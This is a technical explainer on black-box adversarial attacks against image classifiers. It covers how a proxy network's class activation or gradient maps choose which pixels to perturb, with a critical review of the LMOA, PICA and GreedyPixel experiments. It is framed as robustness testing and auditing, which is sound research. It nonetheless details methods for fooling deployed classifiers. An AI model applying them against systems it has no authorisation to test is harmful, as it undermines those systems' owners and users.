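# Using a proxy model's attention map to choose which pixels to perturb in a black-box image classifier

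## What problem is a proxy attention map meant to solve?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that guesses what a picture shows. To test how easily a classifier goes wrong, researchers look for small changes to a picture that change the classifier's guess. This search takes longer when they can't inspect the network's internals and can only send it pictures and read its outputs. A proxy attention map is meant to shorten the search. Researchers run a different network, whose internals they can inspect, on the same picture, find which regions influence its output, and change pixels in those regions.

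The network under test is called the target model, and the open network is called the proxy model (many papers say surrogate or substitute). An attention map is a grid of numbers that show how much each image region matters to a network's output for a given class. Despite the name, it is not the self-attention inside a transformer.

### Classifiers, gradients and access

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes a classifier as a function F that turns an image x, a list of numbers, into one confidence score per class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a second image x′, close to x, that gets a different label even though a person would see the same thing in both. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. An attack is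 targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The quickest way to find a perturbation is to follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value. This is usually the gradient of a loss, a single number that measures how badly the classifier does on the image. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the whole gradient at once by back-propagation, then change every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

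How much of this a tester can do depends on their access to the target. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing about the system. A query consists of sending the target one image and receiving its answer. An attack is score-based if the answer includes confidence scores and decision-based if it is only the label. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds a "no-box" setting, where the tester cannot query the target.

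Scores make a large practical difference because they shift slightly with almost any change to the image, so each query shows whether the last change helped. A label changes only when the image crosses into another class. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries, all highly similar to one another, which the target's owner could notice by watching for runs of near-duplicates. NIST gives a lower figure, typically fewer than 1,000 queries, for recent black-box techniques. Both figures depend heavily on the size of the image, the size of the permitted change and the target, so neither applies to attacks in general.

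### Why test without gradients

A developer can usually access the model's internals, and white-box attacks are the way to test it against a worst-case adversary. But an outside auditor of a deployed service may only be able to send queries, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) gives the evaluation of such services as a use for black-box attacks. Gradients can also be misleading, even for a developer with full access. Some defences mask them, which stalls attacks that follow the gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues give defensive distillation, a retraining method, as a typical case of masking. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded against it every time.

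A failed attack is little evidence that a classifier is robust. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, define robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute that exactly for a network of useful size, so testers run attacks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of test images for which the attack finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the target's answer. This gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. For example, the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. Djilani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the defence works, and their results with other attacks support them, but the 2.17% alone could equally result from a robust model or a poor search for perturbations.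 A proxy attention map is meant to improve that search by guiding which pixels to perturb.

It is less clear that criminals would bother with optimisation. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without running any optimisation.

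### How large a change is

A perturbation needs a size limit, or the tester could simply swap in another picture. Three measures are in common use:

- l0 counts the pixels that change.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the root.
- l-infinity is the largest single change.

Suppose a grey image has two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.4 gives a perturbation with an l0 size of 2, an l2 size of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and an l-infinity size of 0.4. Raising only the first pixel, by 0.5, gives the same l2 size, but l0 falls to 1 and l-infinity rises to 0.5. A method that changes only part of the image tends to have a small l0 size but may make larger changes to each pixel it alters.

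A pixel in a colour image holds three values, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its values change. Other authors call each value a pixel, so two counts for the same perturbation can differ by a factor of three.

### The size of the search

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. A black-box attacker can learn how changing them affects the classifier's output only by querying it.

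The simplest approach estimates the gradient one value at a time. The attacker raises a value slightly and queries the model, lowers it slightly and queries again, then divides the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two settings. That takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for the whole image. Chen and colleagues calculated that Inception-v3, which takes larger inputs, would need 536,406 queries for its 268,203 values. Those queries produce a gradient estimate for only one step, and a targeted attack may need hundreds. They avoided estimating the full gradient by updating small batches of values and sampling important pixels first, so the idea of prioritizing some parts of the image predates the proxy map.

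An attack can also test pixel changes directly, without using a gradient. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lets each colour value of a pixel go up or down by a fixed amount, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations per pixel. A whole 224 × 224 image has 2^150,528 combinations, far too many to test. Testing the pixels one at a time takes eight queries each, or 8,192 for a 32 × 32 image and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 one. The paper's black-box tests allowed at most 20,000 queries. That is enough to test 2,500 pixels, about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, so the result depends heavily on which pixels are chosen.

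A cleverer scheme moves all the values together in a random direction, measures the effect, and averages over many directions. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, prove a general formula for the error of such estimates. If the directions are uniformly random, it follows from their formula that q directions recover a share

q / (D + q − 1)

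of the gradient's squared length, where D is the number of values. With 1,000 directions and 150,528 values the share is 0.66%. Attacks can make progress on estimates that poor, but slowly.

The same formula gives the potential gain from a map. If the tester perturbs only d of the values, and those values hold a share s of the squared gradient, the share recovered becomes s × q / (d + q − 1). When d is a quarter of the image and holds three quarters of the squared gradient, 1,000 directions recover 1.9%, about three times as much as when perturbing the whole image. If that quarter holds only a quarter of the squared gradient, there is no gain, and if it holds less, the restriction lowers the share recovered. Perturbing fewer values therefore helps only if they hold a disproportionately large share of the target's squared gradient.

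Evolutionary algorithms do not use gradients. They keep a population of candidate perturbations, query the target with each, drop the worse ones, and make new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the survivors. A random alteration often helps when there are only a few variables, but with 150,000, a typical alteration helps in some places and hurts in others, and a single score for the whole candidate cannot be used to tell where it helped and where it hurt.

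There is limited evidence that evolutionary attacks struggle as the number of variables grows. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier evolutionary attack coped with small images but performed worse as the dimension rose. Wang and colleagues therefore used a proxy map to reduce the number of variables in their own attack, LMOA. They were arguing for their own method, and they offer comparisons but no theory of why the earlier attack got worse. Their query budget does make the difficulty plausible. A population of 50 run for 200 generations uses 10,000 queries, or about one for every fifteen values in a 224 × 224 image.

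### Three ways to use a proxy

The oldest use of a proxy is to craft the whole perturbation on it and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also changes the target's classification. The search needs no queries to the target, but transfer is unreliable. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made perturbations on one network, ResNet-50, by repeated small gradient steps, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The perturbed images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time and ViT, a transformer, 7.5%. Refinements can raise these rates considerably. One method in the same comparison, GRA, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

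Cheng and colleagues point out that pure transfer has no way to adjust when following the proxy's gradient fails to fool the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a simplified example of this failure, in which the perturbed sample crosses the proxy's class boundary but not the target's. Over 100 samples, transfer alone fooled the target in 29% of runs.

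A proxy can instead suggest a direction, and the tester can check it with queries. Cheng and colleagues tilt their random directions towards the proxy's gradient, more strongly when a few test queries suggest that it resembles the target's. In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) take a step forwards or backwards along the proxy's gradient and keep it if the target's loss gets worse. If neither step works, they draw other directions from the proxy. With ResNet-152 as the proxy and VGG-16 as the target, 99.9% of attacks succeeded, and the median attack took 6 queries. Without the fallback directions, 58.55% succeeded.

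This report covers the most modest use of a proxy, which is to guide only where the tester changes the image. The tester turns a map from the proxy into a mask (the pixels that may change) or a priority order (the pixels to try first), then finds the changes themselves by searching on the target. LMOA and *PICA* (2021), a closely related attack, use a mask, while GreedyPixel uses a priority order.

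The case for using a proxy's attention map instead of its gradient is that the map requires less agreement between the proxy and the target and gives tighter control over how much of the picture changes. Two networks might both depend on a dog's muzzle but disagree about whether a given pixel there should get lighter or darker. The map would still locate useful pixels in that case, even if the gradient's directions were wrong. The drawback is that the map discards the direction that the gradient gives for every value. Lord and colleagues' six queries are also hard to beat, since GreedyPixel spends eight on its first pixel. The two attacks work under different limits, though, because Lord and colleagues bound the l2 size of the perturbation and may change every pixel.

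GreedyPixel's ordering depends on whether pixels with large gradients on the proxy also have large gradients on the target. The signs of the proxy's gradient hardly matter, because the method tests all eight combinations on the target. Wang and colleagues justify the ordering by a slightly different condition, that the two networks' gradients point broadly the same way at each pixel.

### What has to be true for the map to help

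The method rests on a chain of three assumptions:

1. The map is true to the proxy. The regions it marks are the ones that the proxy's output depends on.
2. The target relies on the same regions of the same picture.
3. Those regions are the best ones to change, so that a perturbation there flips the target's label more cheaply than one elsewhere.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Suppose a map marks the dog's head in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The mapping technique may tend to highlight prominent objects, even though the proxy used the grass. Or the proxy may use the head while the target uses the grass. Or both may use the head, but the evidence there is so strong that the easiest way to change the label is to perturb something else.

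The early papers gave little attention to the last of these possibilities. *PICA* and Wang and colleagues' LMOA paper both use the word "Obviously" to introduce the claim that the marked pixels are good ones to attack. The LMOA paper cites an earlier experiment in which changing the foreground fooled a classifier and changing the background did not. But both attacks use a class activation map, which shows where the evidence for a class lies, not necessarily where a small change would do the most damage. A map made from the proxy's gradient measures the proxy's sensitivity directly. For small changes, the third assumption then nearly follows from the first two, and the main question is whether the target is sensitive in the same places. For a search that estimates gradients from random directions, the assumptions reduce to one condition that the tester cannot check, which is that the marked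 region's share of the target's squared gradient is larger than its share of the image.

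## How is the map computed and turned into a choice of pixels?

The usual proxy is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to one visual pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern appears. The first layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges, on fine grids, while the last layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, on much coarser grids. An attention map can be computed from the last layers' feature maps or traced back to the pixels, and the two methods measure different things.

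### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map (CAM) for networks with a simple ending. Such a network adds up each of its last feature maps over all positions, which gives one total per pattern, and computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of those totals. (In practice it averages instead of adding, a step called global average pooling, but that only rescales the score.) Write f_k(x, y) for the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and w_k^c for the weight that links pattern k to class c. Applying the weights before adding over positions leads to the same score, and the intermediate result is the map:

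M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

Here Σ_k is a sum over all feature maps. The values in the attention map's cells add up to the class score, so each value is that cell's contribution to the score.

Suppose a tiny network has two 3 × 3 feature maps. The first counts towards the class with weight 2, and the second counts against it with weight −1.

```
feature map 1     feature map 2     class activation map
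  0  1  0           2  0  0           -2   2   0
  1  3  1           0  1  0            2   5   2
  0  1  0           0  0  2            0   2  -2
```

The centre cell is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The nine cells add up to 9, which equals the score computed the ordinary way. The feature maps total 7 and 5, so that score is 2 × 7 − 1 × 5 = 9.

A CAM therefore needs the last feature maps, which come from one ordinary run of the network, and the weights of the last layer, but not gradients. *PICA* and the LMOA paper by Wang and colleagues both mistakenly justify the proxy by the attacker's lack of access to the target's gradients. The attacker still needs a proxy, though, because a black-box target doesn't reveal its feature maps or weights either.

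Both papers' proxy was SqueezeNet, a small network that makes the calculation even simpler. Its last convolutional layer produces a separate grid for each of 1,000 classes. MathWorks' *Investigate Network Predictions Using Class Activation Mapping*, a worked example for Matlab, points out that this output is already the class activation map once the network has replaced negative values with zero. The tester only has to pick the grid for the right class.

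### Grad-CAM

CAM doesn't work on networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, because each output of those layers depends on every input, which mixes the positions together. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers and retrained, which raised the classification error of their VGG network from 31.2% to 33.4%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, left the network alone and took the weights from its gradients instead. Their method runs the image through the network, picks a class c, and back-propagates the class score y^c as far as the last feature maps A^k. Averaging the gradient over the Z cells of each feature map gives that map's weight:

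α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

The map is then

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

where ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. In the 3 × 3 example, adding one unit to any cell of the first feature map raises the score by 2, and adding one to any cell of the second lowers it by 1. The averages are therefore 2 and −1, the weights that CAM uses, and the only difference in the result is that the two corners at −2 become 0. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the general version of this, that Grad-CAM's weights match CAM's on any network where CAM applies.

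They removed the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and found that without this step the map sometimes highlighted more than the intended object. Removing them makes sense for explaining a classification, but the benefit to an attacker is less obvious, because the map no longer shows where the evidence against the class is. In the example, that evidence is in the two corners, and strengthening it lowers the score just as weakening the centre does.

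### The input-gradient map

An input-gradient map skips the feature maps and measures each pixel directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the class score near a given image I₀ by a linear function whose slopes are the gradient

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀

A colour pixel has three slopes, one for each colour value, and the map keeps the largest after dropping the signs:

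M_ij = max over the three colours of |w|

Computing the map takes one full back-propagation pass and works on any network that allows back-propagation to the input. The map has the same resolution as the picture. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) notes that dropping the gradient's sign loses the direction in which the pixel should change.

The linear approximation holds only close to the original image. GreedyPixel, the attack by Wang and colleagues, works through the pixels in a fixed order set by the proxy's gradient map. After it has changed a few hundred pixels, the proxy's gradient at the new image could give a different order.

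### Evidence and sensitivity

CAM and Grad-CAM produce evidence maps, which show which parts of the image contribute most to the class score. The input-gradient map is a sensitivity map, which shows where a small change moves the score most. The two kinds of map can rank pixels differently. Suppose a linear score depends on two pixels, the first with brightness 0.9 and weight 1, and the second with brightness 0.1 and weight 4. The first contributes 0.9 to the score and the second 0.4, so an evidence map ranks the first higher. But darkening the first by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, while darkening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.4, so a sensitivity map ranks the second higher.

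The same difference appears in real photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A sensitivity map marks the flowers because changing them to reveal more of the bird would probably raise the rooster score, but the flowers did not lead the network to recognise a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains the difference with two questions about a car detector: what makes this image a car, and what would make it more or less of a car?

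Those papers count this against sensitivity maps because they aim to explain a classification. An attacker wants to change the classification, so the second question is closer to the attacker's purpose. The better map then depends on how large a change is allowed. In the two-pixel example, a tester who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 should pick the second pixel, while one who may black out a whole pixel should pick the first and remove 0.9.

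Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which removes the information about where the gradient is large, so the result is not a sensitivity map despite its name. In the networks CAM requires, the score already has the same gradient at every cell of a given feature map. An extra unit of the first pattern adds 2 to the score whether it appears in an empty corner or in the centre. All the variation across a CAM therefore comes from where the patterns already appear, which makes it a weak guide to where a small perturbation would make them appear or vanish.

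A map that locates objects more accurately isn't necessarily better for choosing which pixels to perturb. When Zhou and colleagues used maps from versions of GoogLeNet to draw boxes around objects, the error was 43.0% with CAM and 50.6% with input gradients. A map does well on that test if it covers the whole object, but the best pixels to perturb may be a small part of the object or lie outside it.

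### Which class to draw

Each of these maps is for one class, and the proxy can produce a map for any class it can predict. If the proxy and the target give the picture the same label, that label is the natural choice. *PICA* uses the map for the predicted class but doesn't specify which network's prediction to use when the two disagree.

An untargeted attack aims to lower the target's score for its current label, which one query reveals. The map should therefore be drawn for that label, even if the proxy scores another label higher. In an example from MathWorks, a network labels a photograph of a coffee cup "buckle" because it has focused on a watch strap in the same picture. If that network were the proxy and the target had correctly identified the cup, a map for "buckle" would direct the search to the strap. Drawing the map for the target's label is possible only if the proxy has that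 label among its own classes. This is likely if both networks were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but not if the target uses specialised labels.

It is unclear how often the choice of class matters. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. But Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found much less separation when they compared the maps for a network's top two classes across several hundred images. They tested whether the top 5% of pixels in each map typically overlapped by less than half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they could show this on DenseNet-201 but not on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt, and the DenseNet result disappeared when they took the map from a different late layer. Some overlap is reasonable, since the two most likely classes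 are often similar animals or objects. The study included only images that the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't cover the case where the proxy is wrong.

A map for a single class also leaves out competing classes. A label changes when another class's score overtakes the current one's, which can happen because the rival's score rises or the current one falls. Simonyan and colleagues' map has this limitation because it uses the gradient of one class's raw score. GreedyPixel instead takes the gradient of the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Similarly, with CAM, subtracting the rival's map from the current label's map gives a map whose cells add up to the difference between the two scores. If the target returns scores, they should again be used to choose the rival, since the proxy's second choice may be a different class.

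### From a coarse grid to full resolution

A CAM is computed on a grid far coarser than the image. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) lists a last layer of 13 × 13 cells for an input of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers about 297 pixels, or 891 colour values. The original GoogLeNet has a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers over 1,000 pixels.

The tester enlarges the grid to get a value for every pixel. The crudest way is to give every pixel in a block the value of its cell. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the nearest cells according to how close each one is. Between the centre of the 3 × 3 example (5) and the cell beside it (2), the value falls to 4.25 a quarter of the way across, 3.5 halfway and 2.75 three quarters of the way. The result looks smooth and detailed, but all its values are calculated from the nine in the original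 grid.

Enlarging the map spreads high values into neighbouring regions and blurs any detail smaller than a cell, so the dog's ear and the patch of sky beside it may get nearly the same value. The cells are also imprecise, because each cell in a late feature map responds to a patch of the picture that can be much larger than the cell's block, and the evidence may lie anywhere in that patch.

A finer grid can improve localisation but make the network's classifications less accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 × 14 grid, and the localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0% while the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. MathWorks suggests feeding the network a larger image, but warns that its predictions may get worse. An input-gradient map needs resizing only if the target and proxy take images of different sizes.

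### From values to pixels

The simplest rule keeps every pixel whose value in the map isn't zero. Both *PICA* and the LMOA paper write it as p = 1 where u ≠ 0 and p = 0 elsewhere. Here u is the map's value, and p = 1 marks a pixel the search may change. How many pixels this excludes depends on steps that aren't in the formula. The 3 × 3 map has two zeros, so the rule keeps seven cells, including the two negative ones. If the tester first sets negative values to zero, the rule keeps five. A threshold at half the maximum, 2.5, keeps only the centre.

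The table gives these counts as shares of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 picture. For the last two rows, negative values are set to zero before the map is enlarged. For the interpolated figures, pixels beyond the outermost cell centres take the value at the edge.

| Rule | Cells kept | Values kept, enlarged in blocks | Values kept, enlarged by interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero | 7 of 9 | 117,077 (78%) | 142,165 (94%) |
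| Non-zero, no negatives | 5 of 9 | 83,627 (56%) | 133,803 (89%) |
| Above half the maximum | 1 of 9 | 16,725 (11%) | about 25,700 (17%) |

With only nine cells, interpolation makes the non-zero rule almost useless, because any pixel between a zero cell and a positive one gets a value above zero. The effect would be smaller on a 13 × 13 grid, where interpolation would mostly add a border around each marked region, though that border could still hold thousands of values. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the cells before enlarging the map.

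Software defaults can also change the mask. The display code in MathWorks' example enlarges the map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and sets everything below 0.2 to zero. Rescaling the nine cells directly turns −2 into 0, 0 into 0.29, 2 into 0.57 and 5 into 1. The non-zero rule then still keeps seven cells, but it drops the two negative corners and keeps the two cells that contributed nothing. The LMOA and *PICA* experiments ran in Matlab, so code like this may have produced their masks, but neither paper says so. The papers also don't report what share of the pixels their masks kept, so a reader can't tell how much smaller the search became.

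An explicit threshold is easier to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues kept values above 20% of the maximum when drawing their boxes, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Either threshold keeps five cells of the 3 × 3 map. The number of pixels kept still varies from picture to picture, with fewer kept when the map has one sharp peak than when it is flat.

Keeping the top k pixels instead fixes how many are selected. The 5% that Williamson and colleagues used comes to 2,509 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or 7,526 colour values. The size of the search is then predictable, but the rule keeps just as many pixels when the map is nearly flat and the choice is close to arbitrary. Ties are a problem on coarse grids. In the example, the top three cells are the centre and any two of the four cells with value 2. With block enlargement, each SqueezeNet cell gives about 297 pixels the same value.

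Ranking the pixels by their map values uses every pixel and needs no cut-off. Rescaling the map doesn't change the ranking. The ranking does need a fine-grained map, because in a coarse one most of the order within each cell comes from interpolation. GreedyPixel's gradient map is fine-grained enough.

The last option is to draw pixels at random, with probabilities proportional to the map's values. With negative values set to zero, the example's values add up to 13, so each draw has a 5/13 (38%) chance of picking the centre, a 15% chance of picking each of the four cells beside it, and no chance of picking a corner. Mixing in a small uniform probability gives the corners a chance. If one draw in ten is made uniformly from all the cells, each corner comes up 1.1% of the time and the centre still comes up 36% of the time. Sampling suits searches that already make random changes, and it is less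 sensitive than ranking to small differences between values.

### What a mask excludes and a ranking postpones

Suppose the target is most sensitive in one of the corners where the proxy's map is zero. A five-cell mask excludes that corner, so if no perturbation inside the mask changes the label, the attack fails no matter how many queries it makes. The tester could then mistake a bad map for a robust classifier. A ranking puts the corner last but still lets the attack try it. Sampling also lets the attack try it if part of the probability is spread uniformly across all cells.

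Whether the search reaches the corner depends on the query budget. GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so getting through the five higher-ranked cells of a 224 × 224 picture takes about 223,000 queries, but its black-box tests allowed only 20,000. With that budget, the ranking excludes the corner as completely as the mask does. On a 32 × 32 picture, the same five cells take about 4,550 queries and a full pass takes 8,192, so the search does reach the corner. The map's mistake then slows the search but doesn't rule out success.

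A mask still suits evolutionary search better, because it reduces the number of variables. A ranking keeps all the variables and only sets the order in which they are tried, so it fits a search that goes pixel by pixel. A tester who needs a mask can start with a narrow one and lower the threshold whenever the search stalls, which brings back the excluded pixels in stages.

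## What did the experiments that introduced the idea show?

Jie Wang, Zhaoxia Yin and their co-authors introduced two attacks, LMOA and PICA, in 2021. Each attack takes a mask from SqueezeNet and then runs an evolutionary search on the target. Wang and colleagues posted the LMOA paper that January and also presented it as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

LMOA's search tries to push down the target's confidence in the true class while keeping the perturbation small.

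### Two goals at once

Write z for the perturbation and F_c for the target's confidence in the true class. LMOA looks for a z that is zero outside the mask and makes both of these small:

f₁(z) = F_c(x + z)  and  f₂(z) = ‖z‖₂

The first takes one query to measure. The second is the perturbation's l2 size, which the attacker can calculate without the target.

The two goals conflict because a larger perturbation can usually lower the confidence further. The tester can combine them into a single objective, f₁ + λf₂, but must then choose the weight λ in advance. A multiobjective search keeps the two objectives separate and looks for a range of good compromises. One perturbation dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. A perturbation is Pareto-optimal if no other permitted perturbation dominates it, and the set of all Pareto-optimal perturbations is the Pareto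 front.

Leaving the image unchanged is Pareto-optimal, because no other perturbation is as small. Such a search therefore keeps some candidates that are useless as attacks. The target's scores add up to 1, so the label can't have changed while the model's confidence in the true class is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the label changes only once another class has a higher score, which f₁ doesn't measure.

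### One generation of the search

PICA uses NSGA-II, a standard multiobjective algorithm. Suppose its population has four candidates, A to D. The algorithm chooses each parent by comparing two candidates and taking the better one. It then mixes the parents' values and randomly alters some of the results to make four children, E to H. The attacker queries the target with each child. There are now eight candidates for the four places in the next population.

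| Candidate | True-class confidence | l2 size | Dominated by another? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 | No | Kept |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | No | Kept |
| C | 0.40 | 5 | Yes, by B | Dropped |
| D | 0.05 | 9 | No | Kept |
| E | 0.55 | 3 | No | Dropped |
| F | 0.25 | 6 | No | Kept |
| G | 0.70 | 7 | Yes, by B and others | Dropped |
| H | 0.10 | 8 | No | Dropped |

NSGA-II fills the places with undominated candidates first. Here there are six for four places, so it breaks the tie by favouring candidates with few others near them. It always keeps the two ends of the range, A and D. For each of the rest, it measures the gap between the neighbours on either side for each goal, as a share of the full range, and adds the two gaps. The totals are 0.83 for E, 0.97 for B, 0.94 for F and 0.79 for H, so the next generation starts from A, B, D and F.

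Candidate A doesn't fool the target, but the search keeps it because it is small. It may still be a useful parent, though the search uses part of its population, and so part of its queries, on perturbations that don't change the label. In exchange, the tester gets a choice of candidates, and would normally take the smallest one that changes the label.

### LMOA's optimiser

LMOA replaces NSGA-II with MOEA/PSL, an algorithm for problems with very many variables, most of which are zero in the best solutions. MOEA/PSL stores each candidate solution as two lists, one showing whether to change each variable and the other giving the amount of the change.

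During the search, MOEA/PSL trains two small neural networks on the best candidates found so far. One learns to compress the yes-or-no lists into short codes, and the other does the same for the amounts. This training uses no queries. The algorithm makes some children by mixing short codes and expanding the result to full length, and the rest by mixing the full lists. It makes more of whichever kind has been surviving more often.

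MOEA/PSL itself reduces the number of variables, using the target's outputs to learn which ones to leave unchanged. LMOA therefore narrows the search twice, once with SqueezeNet's attention map and once inside the optimiser. A good result for the whole attack doesn't show how much either step contributed.

### PICA's extra reduction

PICA uses a simpler optimiser but excludes more pixels before the search starts. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so within the marked region PICA lets the search change only one of every two neighbours. If a mask keeps half of a 224 × 224 picture, 75,264 colour values remain, and skipping every other pixel reduces them to 37,632.

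Unlike the attention map, skipping uses no information about what the picture shows. It would remove half the pixels of a dog's muzzle and half those of a lawn. If skipping helps, the number of variables must matter regardless of whether the remaining pixels are the important ones.

### How often the attacks succeeded

Wang and colleagues tested LMOA against two large convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 queries per photograph. The attack reduced ResNet-101's accuracy on these photographs from 77.1% to 0% and Inception-v3's from 78.4% to 0%.

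The attack succeeded in all 1,542 attempts on one target and all 1,568 on the other, far too many to be luck. Although SqueezeNet is a much smaller network than either target, its masks never left out so many pixels that the attack failed.

This is a weak test of the map, though. LMOA minimises the l2 size of the perturbation rather than capping it, so a poorly placed mask could lead to a larger perturbation instead of a failed attack. The non-zero rule can also produce masks that cover most of the image, which will usually include some of the pixels that matter.

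The PICA experiment was smaller, with 100 ImageNet photographs and the same two targets, but it compared PICA with a direct competitor, an evolutionary attack that Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono published in 2019. That attack divides the image into blocks and uses a different optimiser, MOEA/D, which splits the trade-off into many single-goal problems and solves them at the same time.

| Target | Accuracy before attack | After the 2019 attack | After PICA |
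|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 85% | 7% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 83% | 18% | 2% |

The success rates were 92% against 100% on ResNet-101, and 78% against 98% on Inception-v3. The sample is small, but the advantage is probably real. Even on ResNet-101, where the gap is only seven photographs, two equally good attacks would produce a seven-to-none split about 1.6% of the time.

The target models also assigned higher confidence to the wrong class after PICA. On one photograph, ResNet-101's confidence in the wrong class was 46.79% after the baseline attack and 92.02% after PICA. On another, Inception-v3's went from 28.38% to 97.86%. These are selected examples, and higher confidence isn't necessarily better, because the baseline attack had already changed the label and raising confidence further usually requires a larger perturbation. However, the PICA paper's side-by-side pictures show visible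 noise in some of the baseline's images and cleaner images from PICA.

PICA differs from the 2019 attack in its mask, pixel skipping and optimiser, and it perturbs single pixels while the older attack perturbs blocks. Any of these differences could account for most of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show why PICA did better.

### The tests of the map itself

Researchers usually measure what one part of a method contributes with an ablation, in which they remove that part, keep everything else the same, and run the method again. Both papers include an ablation of the attention map, each on a single randomly chosen photograph.

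In PICA's version, the search ran once on the whole picture after pixel skipping and once on only the marked region. With the map, the search changed fewer pixels, and the changes weren't unacceptably strong. The paper presents this as evidence for the value of spatial information. However, fewer pixels would be expected to change because the mask forbids changes elsewhere, and a random mask would have had the same effect. The attack's success without a large increase in strength is more informative, but a single picture is very weak evidence for it.

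PICA tested pixel skipping the same way, again on one random photograph. The attack succeeded both with and without skipping, but the perturbation was stronger without it. The search without skipping could change every pixel that the search with skipping could, so in principle it could have found the same perturbation or a better one. It found a worse one because it didn't search the larger space well enough. The curse of dimensionality would have this effect, but with a random search and only one picture, the difference could also be chance.

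Skipping seems to help even though it doesn't depend on the picture's content. If this effect is real, the attention map might also help just by shrinking the search, and the places it highlights might be no better than any others.

Neither paper tried a random mask of the same size, which would separate these explanations. If the proxy's mask beat the random mask with the same optimiser and number of queries, the location of the pixels would have to matter. But scattered random pixels differ from a proxy mask in shape as well as location, and the objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the centre. A mask borrowed from a different photograph would keep the typical shape and position, and would show whether this picture's map adds anything to a general preference for the middle. GreedyPixel later made a similar comparison for priority orders, testing a proxy map against a random order.

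The experiments also lacked a control that used the target's own map. An attacker couldn't compute this map, but the researchers could have, because ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 are public networks and both have the simple final layers that a class activation map requires. If the target's own map had worked much better than SqueezeNet's, the problem would be the disagreement between the two networks. If it had worked no better than a random mask, the problem would be this kind of map, and a more faithful proxy wouldn't have helped.

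Success rates alone wouldn't have been enough for either comparison. LMOA already succeeds on every photograph, so no alternative could have a higher rate, and many might match it. Each comparison would also need the number of queries before the label first changes, or the size of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries.

### Whether the choice of proxy matters

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues state that the choice of proxy makes little difference to LMOA, but they give no data for this.

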